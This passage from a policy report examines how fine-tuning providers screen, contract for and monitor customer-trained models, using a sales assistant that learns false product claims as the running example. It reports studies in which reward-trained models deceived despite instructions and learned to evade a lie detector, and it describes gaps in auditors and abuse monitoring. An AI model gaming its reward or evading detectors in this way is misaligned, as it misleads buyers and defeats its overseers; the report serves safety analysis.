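False sales claims fit none of the categories well. The illicit category covers instructions for committing illicit acts, so a model might pass even if it misled shoppers itself, though it might fail for teaching a user to defraud them. The advice category is broad enough to let OpenAI include some dangerous falsehoods, such as invented medical benefits, but a false claim that a watch case is made of silicone would not fit well there.

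OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure that a model suits its intended use. It recommended its own testing product, Evals, for this. According to its retirement schedule, OpenAI planned to close Evals on 30 November 2026, five weeks before the last day existing customers can start fine-tuning jobs. It directs customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

### Microsoft's four categories

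Microsoft's checks matter more as OpenAI leaves the fine-tuning market. In early 2026, Microsoft told customers that from April it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. The first examines the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and Microsoft tells the customer which categories it found and does not charge for the job. In the second check, after training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for the same four kinds of harm, using the approach it applies to base models. If harmful answers exceed an acceptable rate, the customer cannot deploy the model and is not charged for the training.

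Microsoft's safety evaluators report these results as a defect rate, the percentage of responses with undesired content. Customers cannot change the thresholds, even by loosening the content filter on their own deployments.

On the same page, Microsoft names manipulation as one of the risks that fine-tuned models increase, along with harmful content, human-like behaviour and privacy problems. Manipulation is the risk most relevant to sales training, but none of the four tested categories covers it, and Microsoft describes no separate test for it.

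Microsoft stores only the evaluation's verdict, "deployable or not deployable", and keeps no training data from the evaluation. This protects the customer's confidential material, but if a model later harmed someone, an investigator could learn from the stored result only that the model had passed, not by how much.

According to the May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a fine-tuning job can deploy the partly trained model once safety evaluations are complete. Pausing works only for OpenAI models. Microsoft's description of its two checks also covers only OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4), not the open-weight models Microsoft has since added, such as Llama 3.3 and Qwen-32B.

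### The unexamined grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning, a provider can infer little from the training file about what the model will learn. The shoe shop's file would contain shoppers' questions, perhaps with product details, but no sales pitches, because the model writes those during training. The provider would have to examine the grader to discover that the shop was rewarding only predicted purchases.

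Neither company's guide to reinforcement fine-tuning describes such a review. Microsoft sets technical limits on Python graders regardless of what the code rewards. OpenAI restricted the form of the grader. According to *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, customers could not use human graders, other companies' models or models they had fine-tuned themselves. These rules would probably have allowed a simple purchase predictor as a grader.

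Reviewing graders would be harder than screening text. A purchase predictor is a set of numerical weights, so a reviewer can't read it for harmful content. The reviewer could still ask simple questions, such as whether any part of the score depends on accuracy. The provider could also give the grader pairs of answers that are identical except for one false claim and see which answer scores higher. This test would take minutes, and the provider could run it before training, but it would cover only the claims the reviewer thought to try.

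### The rejected election job

OpenAI can refuse a fine-tuning job because of its subject. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini to write campaign statements, OpenAI flagged the job as unsafe and declined it. Their sales and social media jobs went ahead, and they used the finished models in further tests, so those models must have passed whatever release checks OpenAI applied at the time. El and Zou concluded that OpenAI had strict safeguards for elections but no comparable limits on training for sales or engagement.

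This is one team's experience with one base model. The single refusal is weak evidence of a general rule on elections, because the screening also stops files in which their owners can find nothing wrong. The accepted jobs show that OpenAI had no blanket ban on training a model to win sales, though it might still reject some sales jobs, such as one full of fake cures.

A ban by subject would also work poorly for sales, because companies have many legitimate reasons to train a model on marketing text. Even in El and Zou's experiments, someone reading the pitches would have seen mostly accurate advertising. To find the problem, a provider would have to compare the product claims in the trained model's output with the facts.

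### An automated auditor

Screening training data cannot reliably stop a customer who sets out to train a harmful model. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on OpenAI's service in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*. Investigating the data and the finished model together is more thorough. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to do this.

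The auditor can read the training data, query both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run a standard test of 330 harmful requests. It can also adapt that test to the customer's data, for instance by using instructions from the training file. After about 20 steps, it gives the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider blocks any job that scores above a chosen level.

Egler and colleagues tested the auditor on 13 models they had trained through OpenAI's service, eight deliberately harmful and five benign. They audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of benign ones per set. The table shows the share of harmful-model audits in which the auditor flagged the model, at three false-alarm rates.

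| What the auditor could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of all the data | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

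The best-known result, the 56.2 per cent detection rate in the last row (90 of the 160 audits), is less reliable than it looks. With only 100 benign audits, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent is a single audit, so one unusually high score can greatly change the result. That probably explains why the detection rate jumps from 4.2 to 56.2 per cent when the auditor can run code, while the rates in the right-hand column barely differ. The set of tools in the fourth row separated harmful from benign models better overall and still caught 45.3 per cent with no false alarms.

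In another experiment, ten auditors investigated each job using only the training data and questions to the models, and an eleventh reviewed their work and gave the final score. This caught 49.4 per cent of the harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6 per cent for a single auditor with the same tools. Running eleven auditors costs more, and Egler and colleagues regard cost as one of the obstacles to using the auditor in practice. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, so a newer one might do better.

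Customers who damage a model by accident present a different problem. Egler and colleagues counted a model as benign if nobody had meant to make it harmful. One of their five benign models was trained on Alpaca, which weakened refusals in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Another was trained on text in Kashmiri and sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very useful. When the auditor gave such models high risk scores, Egler and colleagues counted a false alarm, although they accepted that its reasons were sometimes sound. Subtle accidental damage remained hard to classify, and a persistent auditor could also get harmful answers from a normal model.

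A shop that trains a sales model by rewarding it for purchases usually doesn't intend to deceive anyone, so it would pass a test for bad intentions. The provider would need to know what the model does, whatever the customer intended.

The auditor has two further gaps for this purpose. First, its instructions focus on whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether it gives harmful answers to harmless ones. A false claim about a shoe might count as a harmful answer, but none of the 13 models had been trained on sales. Second, all 13 had learned from example answers. After a reinforcement job, an auditor would find only prompts in the training file, so it would also need access to the grader.

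### What false alarms cost

OpenAI's service has trained hundreds of thousands of models, and at that scale even a small rate of false alarms affects many customers. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 jobs are deliberately harmful. At the rates in the last row of the table, the auditor would catch 56 of them and wrongly stop about 1,000 legitimate jobs, so 95 per cent of its alarms would be false. If the provider accepted a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the auditor would catch four more harmful jobs and stop about 4,000 more legitimate ones. Ordinary jobs might cause fewer false alarms than these five models, some of which Egler and colleagues chose because they were difficult to judge.

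Two customers complained on OpenAI's forum that they could not fine-tune models on files that had passed OpenAI's public moderation model. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer could not train GPT-4.1 mini or several related models on a file that had been accepted for GPT-3.5. The customer had checked every entry with the moderation model at a very strict setting, and none were flagged. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, the other customer had removed the few flagged entries, but the job still failed. That customer asked whether OpenAI applied a stricter test to training files or added up small risks across the whole file.

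Either explanation is possible. OpenAI's refusal message is also consistent with a third, that a file can fail because of what it would teach the model overall. Checking entries one at a time would not reveal that. Customers who don't know why a file failed have to guess what to change.

A model can also fail the provider's tests after training. The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals* had trained GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis, a low-risk task. When new versions began failing OpenAI's tests, the customer repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data and settings, and it failed too. A reply in the thread said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this, and that customers might need to wait a day or two before retrying jobs that had already been rejected. The fault seems to have been in OpenAI's testing.

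These are customers' own accounts, and nobody else in the threads examined their data, so they don't establish how often OpenAI refuses clean jobs. Still, complaints like these are a reason a provider might hesitate to add another test. One customer complained of spending time and money on a dataset that OpenAI blocked a month later. A business in that position may move to a less strict host, in which case the first provider loses a sale and end users are no safer.

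A test for deception would be especially prone to false alarms, because enthusiasm is normal in advertising. A test that counted "the most comfortable shoe you'll ever wear" as a false statement of fact would block a large share of honest shops.

### What a test for commercial deception would need

Existing experiments contain most of what a workable test needs. The test first needs a set of product facts, because a judge cannot tell whether a shoe described as "waterproof" really is without knowing what it is made of. Microsoft already sells a measure of groundedness, meaning how closely an answer keeps to its source material, though as a tool for customers' own evaluations. A provider could use a similar measure to sort every claim in a reply by whether the product facts support it, contradict it or give no basis for it, leaving out praise that nobody could check.

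Some of this testing needs no judging model. El and Zou's test for disinformation checks only whether the text contains figures that are missing from its source, and a short program could check weights, prices and battery lives in much the same way. Omissions are harder to detect, because a model that never mentions a shoe's poor grip on wet rock has made no false claim. To catch them, the test would also need a list of facts that the model must disclose when a buyer asks.

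Providers should use simulated buyers to question the fine-tuned model. A useful set would include the kinds of people whom models exploited in earlier experiments, such as trusting or distressed people, and buyers who would not buy if the model answered their question honestly. Providers should separate the results by type of buyer, since an average can hide a model that misleads only a few. Microsoft already simulates conversations with fine-tuned models in its safety check, so it would need new scripts and facts more than a new system.

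The test should also match the conditions in which the model will be used. Microsoft tells customers to give a fine-tuned chat model the same standing instructions they used in training, because it may otherwise behave differently. A provider that tested the shoe shop's model without those instructions could miss behaviour that shoppers would see.

The provider should then test the base model with the same buyers, instructions and product facts. The comparison separates the effect of the customer's training from faults that were already there. It also makes an imperfect judge more useful, because most of the judge's false alarms appear in both results and cancel out. Suppose a judge catches 80 per cent of misleading replies but wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. If 2 per cent of the base model's replies are misleading, the judge will flag 3.6 per cent of all its replies. If training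 doubles the true rate to 4 per cent, the judge will flag 5.1 per cent. Both figures overstate the true rate, but the measured rise is 1.6 points, against a true rise of 2.

Detecting small changes takes many conversations. The table gives the approximate number of replies needed from each model, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, if the judge makes no mistakes.

| Misleading replies, base model | Misleading replies, trained model | Replies needed from each |
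|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3% | 37,000 |
| 2% | 3% | 3,800 |
| 2% | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2% | 10% | 130 |

El and Zou had 1,024 pitches from each model, too few to confirm most of the increases they found. A provider could generate several thousand replies cheaply, since no real shopper has to read them. It could easily detect fabrication on the scale seen in the courtroom experiment, and would probably detect a doubling. A test of reasonable size would usually miss a rise from 2 to 2.3 per cent.

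Some harmless models would also fail by chance. At that level of significance, about 2.5 per cent of models that were no worse than their base model would appear worse, or 2,500 in every 100,000 jobs. Requiring a model to fail two independent tests would reduce this to about 60. But a model bad enough to fail one test 80 per cent of the time would fail both only 64 per cent of the time.

To decide whether to release a model, the provider would need to limit both its rate of misleading replies and any increase in that rate from training. If the provider limited only the increase, it could release a model that misled buyers in 8 per cent of replies because the base model had done so in 10 per cent. If it only required the rate to be below 5 per cent, every sales model that El and Zou tested for misrepresentation would have passed, including one whose rate of flagged pitches rose by more than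 half.

The provider has both versions of the model but usually lacks the customer's product facts. It could ask for them at the start of a job, just as Microsoft already requires a grader and a validation file for reinforcement fine-tuning. A shop with thousands of products could send a sample of its catalogue. If the shop sent false specifications, its model could pass the test by repeating them, and the provider could not easily detect this.

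## What contracts forbid and what providers can see in use

Once a fine-tuned model has passed a provider's pre-release checks, the contract limits what the customer may do with it. OpenAI and Microsoft both forbid customers from deceiving people and can cut off those who do. But neither company has a rule against rewarding a model only for sales. Neither describes a check for false product claims in live conversations, so a customer could break its contract for months without the provider noticing.

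### Bans on deception

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers from using its services "to manipulate or deceive people" or to exploit their vulnerabilities. The examples include deceit, fraud and scams. The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for AI customers is closer to the shoe shop's case because it forbids using the services "to deceive or intentionally misinform (e.g., false advertising)".

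Neither ban clearly covers unintended deception. The shop wanted sales, and training taught its model to promise grip that the shoes lack. The words "intentionally misinform" do not obviously cover that, and a lawyer could argue that a service is "used to deceive" only if someone means to deceive. That argument would weaken once the shop had complaints or test results showing the false claims, because it would then be choosing to keep the model running despite them.

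Microsoft also forbids customers from exploiting a person's age, disability or social or economic situation with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting that person's behaviour, where significant harm is likely. A customer could break this rule without intending to, for example if a sales reward taught a model to press expensive options on people in money trouble. But the rule does not list distress or loneliness, and overpaying for a pair of shoes may not count as significant harm.

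OpenAI also bans political campaigning, even when every statement is true, but not selling. This is consistent with its decisions to refuse El and Zou's election fine-tuning job and accept their sales job.

### Rules about the reward

Unlike a ban on deception, a rule about the training objective might forbid graders that score only purchases, or require part of every score to depend on accuracy. Neither OpenAI's usage policies nor Microsoft's code includes such a rule. Microsoft's code mentions fine-tuning only in an exception that lets customers handle otherwise prohibited content to train safety systems.

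OpenAI does regulate rewards, but for another purpose. Customers may not use its models to supply training material or signals, including scores, rankings, preferences and rewards, for models "intended as alternatives to or substitutes for OpenAI models or services". The ban applies even when a customer supplies them for someone else's training. OpenAI says that training on its outputs can pass on capabilities without the safeguards. The ban also protects OpenAI from competitors. It shows that a provider can write a detailed rule about reward signals.

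The shoe shop could break this rule even while moving to another host. Suppose it trains a Qwen model on Bedrock to replace its fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and uses an OpenAI model to score the answers. OpenAI might consider the new model a substitute for its own, unless the shop's contract permits the use. The shop would then be in breach because an OpenAI model produced the scores, whether those scores rewarded honesty or sales.

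### Who tests and who pays

The main terms make the customer responsible for most of the work of checking a model. The table draws on the policies above and OpenAI's standard business contract of May 2025.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Deceiving consumers | Banned | Banned, with false advertising as an example |
| Rule on the customer's reward | Only for training models that compete with OpenAI's | None in the code of conduct |
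| Testing the model in use | Customer is "solely responsible" for evaluating accuracy | Customer's application must be "tested thoroughly, continuously" |
| Suspension | For a breach, a legal requirement or a security emergency | For a breach, "at Microsoft's sole discretion" |
| Legal claims over output that the company covers | Intellectual property | Certain intellectual property claims |
| Cover after fine-tuning | Continues if the customer had the right to use its training files and no other exception applies | Depends on the customer's safeguards and test report; no separate rule for fine-tuned models |

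Microsoft's guidance divides responsibility the same way, making customers who build on its platform accountable for fine-tuning and for their applications' safety systems. Both companies require customers to test, but neither requirement specifies how many conversations a shop must examine or what rate of false claims is too high.

The last two rows of the table concern *indemnities*, promises to pay another party's legal costs and damages. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI indemnifies customers against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. One exception applies when the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files. That exception would be unnecessary if fine-tuning ended the cover, so the cover evidently continues for a fine-tuned model. However, OpenAI excludes trademark claims over output used in trade, so a seller could have to pay its own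 legal costs and damages if a pitch misused a rival's brand name. OpenAI also excludes beta features.

Microsoft's equivalent is a commitment to defend customers against certain intellectual property claims if they meet the conditions in its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. Customers must instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their application for copied content and fix any significant copying they find. They must also keep a report of the results and give it to Microsoft if they face a claim. For tools that do open-ended writing, customers must also turn on two filters, one for copied text and one for attempts to override the model's instructions.

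According to SAMexpert, a software-licensing consultancy, by August 2026 customers had to follow Microsoft's safeguards even if they kept the default settings. Berry (2025), in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft's AI Services*, expected few customers to meet the conditions.

The copyright conditions are a useful precedent for sales models because they require the customer to run a specific test and keep the results. Microsoft could ask for a similar report on false product claims, but its code requires only general testing for "undesirable behaviors".

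OpenAI's contract requires the customer to cover OpenAI's damages and legal costs in third-party claims related to the customer's application. If a shopper trusted the assistant's promise about grip, slipped on wet rock, broke a wrist and sued both the shop and OpenAI, the shop would pay for its own defence and for OpenAI's.

If the shop then brought a claim against OpenAI over its training service, the contract would normally cap the claim at what the shop had paid in the previous 12 months. A shop that spent $5,000 on training and $1,000 a month on using the model could recover at most $17,000. The cap does not apply to what the shop owes OpenAI under its indemnity, or to either side's gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

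These terms divide costs between the shop and OpenAI. Whether they affect the shopper's own rights is a separate legal question. They weaken OpenAI's financial reason to look for deception but do not remove it, because the shop's promise to cover OpenAI's costs is worth very little if the shop goes bankrupt.

### Models with their own licences

When a platform hosts other companies' models, the rules for customers can differ from model to model. Microsoft treats these models in its catalogue as "Non-Microsoft Products", and the licence supplied with each one governs how customers may use it.

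Some licences impose few duties. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer, is released under the MIT License, which allows commercial use and modification and mainly requires attribution (SAMexpert, 2026). A customer who uses the model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, must also follow Microsoft's terms. A customer who downloads it and trains it elsewhere is bound only by the licence and general law.

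Other developers keep more control. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, counts fine-tuned versions of its models as derivatives. Under the model-specific terms published by Microsoft, customers must promise Black Forest Labs that their application will comply with applicable laws, and any breach of the terms ends the licence automatically. A shop whose fine-tuned model produced illegally misleading pictures of its shoes could lose the right to use the model. Language-model developers could set the same condition, but they would still have to detect breaches.

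### Suspending a customer

OpenAI can limit or suspend a customer's access as soon as the customer breaches the contract or its policies. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give notice first, but may act without notice where necessary. Ending the contract takes longer because the customer has 30 days to fix a material breach. Customers can appeal against enforcement decisions. Microsoft's code gives customers fewer assurances because Microsoft alone decides whether to withdraw access.

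Publicly known suspensions would be a poor guide to how often providers use these powers. OpenAI's contract forbids both sides from making public statements about their relationship without written permission. After a suspension, OpenAI may share information about abusive content if the law requires it or if sharing is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. So it might warn a regulator or another company about a deceptive shop without shoppers hearing of it.

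A suspended shop also keeps its conversation logs and purchase records, and can train another model on them elsewhere.

### What a provider receives during training

A provider has to process the training file to fine-tune the model, and may hold it for a long time. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and records of fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes them, even for customers who have arranged for it to keep none of their ordinary conversations. Microsoft stores training data in the customer's own Azure account, where the customer can delete it at any time.

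A provider's access to a customer's grader depends on where the grader runs. OpenAI and Microsoft run customers' Python graders on their own systems, so both receive the code. Microsoft is also testing graders that run on the customer's own server, from which it would receive only the scores.

Bedrock falls between these arrangements. The shop's grader can be a Lambda function under the shop's own account. AWS's *Access and security for Amazon Nova models* tells the customer to let Bedrock call that function, and the example permission allows only that. Bedrock sends the function an answer and gets back a score, without seeing how the function calculated it. Amazon's machines still store and run the code, so a permission rather than a physical barrier keeps Bedrock from reading it.

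Graders that use a judging model are easier to understand because their instructions are in plain language. On Bedrock, the customer's function can send these instructions to a judging model through Bedrock itself. If a person or automated system at the provider checked them, an instruction to rate only how likely the shopper is to buy would make the reward obvious.

The provider also receives every score, and the scores are most informative when read alongside their answers. With 200 prompts and eight answers to each, one pass through the shop's data would produce 1,600 scored answers. A provider with the product specifications could test whether answers containing false claims tended to score higher. It could do this before any shopper used the model, although prompts taken from old chat logs might contain real people's details.

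AWS promises that customers' proprietary data "never leaves AWS's secure, governed environment" during customization. This promise limits where the data goes, but would not by itself prevent an automatic check inside AWS.

### What a provider keeps of live conversations

When a shopper talks to a model on a provider's servers, those servers have to process every word. The customer's arrangement with the provider determines how much of the conversation the provider keeps and whether its staff may read any of it. OpenAI offers or imposes six such arrangements.

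| Arrangement | Conversations available for abuse monitoring |
|---|---|
| Default | Logs may include prompts and responses, normally for up to 30 days |
| Modified Abuse Monitoring | Logs exclude customer content, except for images and files in rare cases |
| Zero Data Retention | The same exclusion, and OpenAI also stops storing chats for features that would otherwise save them |
| Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | Automated monitoring, with storage that the customer controls |
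| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted logs at OpenAI, closed to human reviewers unless the law requires access |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep and read content that its classifiers flag as a possible breach |

Customers need OpenAI's approval to leave the default arrangement. Those who choose Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. After written notice, OpenAI can withdraw these two options from a particular customer for particular models and apply one of the last two arrangements in the table. It can apply Safety Retention only if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". A shop's exaggerated claims about the grip of its shoes would probably not count as such activity.

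Privacy rules can lead customers to arrangements with less monitoring. A business that wants OpenAI to store its data in Europe must first have one of these non-default arrangements. A European shop that is careful about its data may therefore get less human oversight from OpenAI than a shop that never considered where its data is stored.

Even the default retention period is short for consumer complaints. If a shopper buys shoes in August and finds in October that they slip in the rain, OpenAI will usually have deleted its log of the conversation. An investigator would have to rely on the shop's own records.

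Microsoft uses two kinds of live monitoring. The first is a set of filters that can block a prompt or a reply immediately. By default, the text filters check for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm, copied text or code, and attempts to override the model's instructions. Customers can adjust these filters. The only default filter aimed at deception applies to image models and checks for requests for deceptive pictures of political candidates.

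The second is abuse monitoring, which looks for repeated signs that a customer is breaking the code of conduct. The code bans false advertising, so it covers misleading sales conversations. When software detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's conversations for review, normally by an AI model and, if necessary, by Microsoft employees as well. According to Microsoft, employees need a manager's approval and can open only conversations that the system has flagged or that are part of a suspicious pattern. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also based there.

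This system protects privacy well, but it depends on the software flagging a conversation first. Software can recognise a slur from the text, but a claim like "these grip on wet rock" looks like ordinary sales talk even when it is false. Microsoft's reviewers see conversations the software has flagged, not a random sample. If a model misled 3 shoppers in 100, a random sample of 100 conversations would include at least one misleading conversation 95 per cent of the time.

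Approved customers can have Microsoft turn off storage and human review. Microsoft offers this to businesses that handle highly confidential data, or that believe they have no right to let Microsoft's staff read it. Software may still check each conversation as it happens. If it finds signs of severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to accept human review again. Microsoft acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human reviewers.

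### Models beyond the provider's view

A provider that keeps the trained weights can always stop serving the model. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* says that customers cannot download a catalogue model fine-tuned for its serverless service, in which Microsoft runs the model and charges for use. Conversations with such a model pass through Microsoft's systems even if nobody at the company reads them.

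Microsoft's catalogue also offers models for download. The customer chooses where to run a downloaded model and is responsible for how it processes data. If the shoe shop trained one on its own machines, Microsoft could not examine the scores or conversations, or turn the model off.

The original developer can also know little about how its model is used when another company runs the whole service. Microsoft does not give developers the prompts or outputs from models on its serverless service, though it may share a customer's contact details and usage volume. For OpenAI's models on Foundry, Microsoft promises that customers' training data and the models' conversations are not available to OpenAI. Microsoft, not OpenAI, therefore holds the evidence of what Foundry customers have trained o4-mini to do.

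### Confidentiality against detection

There are good reasons for these promises. A shopper may mention a diabetic foot condition, a home address or a recent divorce, and would not expect an AI company's staff to read it. A bank or hospital may have no legal right to let them read its customers' conversations. The shop also has secrets, including which wordings sell and how its grader predicts a purchase. Amazon runs Bedrock and also sells shoes, so a shoe shop that trains there is giving its sales conversations to a competitor.

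The same promises can leave shoppers without protection from the provider. If the provider keeps no conversations and its filters do not check for false claims, it will probably learn about a misleading model only from someone outside the company. Microsoft requires customers to give users a way to report problems, and both Microsoft and OpenAI accept reports of misuse. But Microsoft's code requires the shop only to disclose that it uses AI, not to name the company behind the model, so a misled shopper will most likely complain to the shop. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing" of its services, which is an obstacle for researchers.

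Providers already make exceptions to confidentiality for the worst harms. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even for customers with Zero Data Retention. Few people would accept human review of private conversations to catch exaggerated product claims.

An automatic check would intrude much less. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing already combines automated monitoring with storage that the customer controls. A similar test for false claims could compare replies with the shop's catalogue and report only totals to the provider, such as 37 contradictions in 1,000 replies. The software would still read shoppers' messages. The provider could avoid live conversations entirely by checking the scored answers during training or by questioning the model with simulated buyers, so confidentiality is a much weaker reason not to do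 either.

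## Training methods that reduce deception, and what they cost

Customers and providers can change how a model is trained to make it less deceptive, in addition to using pre-release tests and monitoring to find deception it has already learned. A customer can write stricter instructions, choose cleaner examples or have its grader subtract points for false claims. A provider can limit how much training changes a model, add its own training examples, or save versions from earlier in training for the customer to choose from. The evidence is strongest for penalties for deception, but they require someone to check the model's claims, and the model tends to become less persuasive than one trained only to persuade.

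### Instructions and clean examples

Telling a model to be truthful requires no extra training, but it does little once training rewards falsehoods. El and Zou's sales models and Wei and colleagues' courtroom prosecutor model were all told to be truthful, yet they still made more false claims after training.

Wei and colleagues then gave the prosecutor much more detailed guidance, which defined 31 allowed tactics and 11 forbidden ones. Four of the forbidden tactics distort the facts, for example by inventing evidence. The other seven put improper pressure on the juror, for example through threats or by dictating what to believe.

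In some runs they also trained the prosecutor on clean demonstrations before reinforcement fine-tuning. Either the prosecutor's own base model or OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini produced these by arguing cases from a set of 200. A judging model discarded every game that contained a forbidden tactic, which left 614 games for the prosecutor to imitate. The table gives results for the two main prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, against the stubborn juror.

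| What Wei and colleagues changed | Forbidden tactics per game (4B, 8B) | Rise in juror's belief in guilt (4B, 8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance, before reinforcement fine-tuning | −6.2%, −13.8% | – |
| Guidance and the model's own clean games, before reinforcement fine-tuning | −19.2%, −27.2% | – |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, before reinforcement fine-tuning | −45.1%, −16.4% | – |
| Guidance, after 200 steps with a penalty | −56.7%, −55.3% | +27.3%, +26.0% |
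| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini's clean games, after 200 steps with a penalty | −72.1%, −60.5% | +31.0%, +48.5% |

The gains in the first three rows did not last when Wei and colleagues then rewarded persuasion alone. The models quickly returned to forbidden tactics, although those that had imitated GPT-5.4-mini used them somewhat less. In some games, the prosecutor's written reasoning correctly described the prohibited tactics, but the prosecutor still used them in its argument.

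This may be because, in the formula for training with a drift penalty, instructions and examples lower the starting probability of a false claim but leave its reward unchanged. In the earlier example of two sales pitches, training with a drift penalty of 0.25 raised the share of false pitches from 2 to 53 per cent. If clean examples had first cut the starting share to 1 per cent, the same training would still have raised it to 36 per cent.

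A shop that uses only supervised fine-tuning could check its 1,200 successful conversations against its product specifications and drop those with false claims. It has no later stage of reward-based training that could undo the benefit. Checking the conversations takes work, and dropping some leaves a smaller training file.

### A penalty in the reward

Wei and colleagues next subtracted 0.3 from the prosecutor's reward for each forbidden tactic that the judging model found in a game. The prosecutor could gain at most 0.9 by persuading the stubborn juror. The penalty more than halved the use of forbidden tactics, as the table shows.

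It also limited the models' gains in persuasion. With the penalty and guidance, training increased the models' effect on the juror's belief by about a quarter. Training with the original reward had increased it by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger. Adding demonstrations from GPT-5.4-mini gave the best balance of persuasion and honesty, probably because the models began training with effective honest arguments to build on. The resulting small models balanced the two about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. Demonstrations from the prosecutor's own base model added little.

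Most of the improvement came from less coercion, and false or distorted evidence was harder to remove. Two features of the penalty may help explain this. The judge marked each tactic only as present or absent, so a prosecutor that had invented one witness could invent five more without increasing its penalty. The penalty could also be smaller than the benefit of inventing evidence. If a fake confession raised the juror's belief by 0.4, the prosecutor gained more than it lost even when the judge caught it.

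The same Qwen model applied the penalty and measured the results, so the prosecutors may have learned partly to avoid what that model detects. The human check of its judgments covered some models trained with the penalty, but only at the halfway point of that training. More reassuringly, the pattern was similar when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the juror, and the penalty also reduced forbidden tactics in the house-selling and nutrition tests.

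### How large a penalty needs to be

The shoe shop could write a similar penalty into its own grader. In the two-pitch example, an honest pitch earns 5 points and a false one 6. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of false pitches and the grader subtracts a penalty P for each one caught. A false pitch then earns 6 − 0.8P on average, which is less than 5 when P is above

1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25

With a penalty of 2, a false pitch scores 4.4, which is 0.6 less than an honest one. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a false pitch by exp(−0.6 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.09.

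| Penalty | Average reward for a false pitch | False share after training | Sales per 100 shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 53% | 5.53 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 4.3% | 5.04 |
| 1.25 | 5.0 | 2% | 5.02 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 0.2% | 5.00 |

With a penalty of 2, the shop loses about a tenth of the sales it would make with no penalty. The example exaggerates this loss because it contains only one kind of honest pitch. A real model could look for honest pitches that sell better, as the prosecutors trained with penalties apparently did.

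The necessary penalty rises if the checker also flags honest pitches. If it flagged 10 per cent of them, the penalty would have to exceed 1 ÷ (0.8 − 0.1), or about 1.43, and the model would learn to avoid any honest wording that triggered the checker.

### Falsehoods the checker misses

The calculation assumes every false pitch has the same 80 per cent chance of being caught, but real checkers tend to miss the same kinds of falsehood each time. The shop's checker might compare weights, prices and materials with the specifications but be unable to verify a claim like "mountain guides trust these on wet granite".

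Suppose that a fifth of the false pitches are of a kind the checker always misses. These keep their full reward of 6, so training multiplies their odds by 55 while nearly eliminating the other false pitches. After training, about 18 per cent of all pitches are false instead of 0.2 per cent, and almost all of those are the kind the checker misses. A penalty of 200 would not change that, because it would never apply to them. If the checker missed only a twentieth of false pitches, the false share would fall to 5 per cent. If it still missed a fifth, doubling the drift penalty to 0.5 would reduce the share to 3 per cent.

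In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) found that training with a lie detector can lead a model either to be honest or to evade the detector. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions whose true answers were in its instructions, using a detector that read the original model's internal activity. They gave 2 points for a lie the detector missed, 1 for a truthful answer and −1 for a lie it caught. They then turned these scores into simulated preferences and trained a reward model on them.

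With Group Relative Policy Optimization, the algorithm Bedrock uses, the models lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers when the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies. If the detector had caught lies at random, lying would no longer have earned more reward than honesty once it caught more than a third of them, but the models had learned which lies it missed. A model trained with a detector that caught 95 per cent of lies lied in 8 per cent of its answers.

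With a detector that caught roughly 70 per cent of lies, the rate of lying also fell towards zero as the drift penalty rose. Direct preference optimization kept the rate of lying below 25 per cent at realistic detection rates, probably because a model that learns from supplied answers has less chance to try out lies and find which ones the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave advise developers to use a separate monitor that plays no part in training, so that the model cannot adapt to it. For example, the shop could have a person check a random sample of pitches against the actual shoes.

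### Why spotting fabrications was not enough

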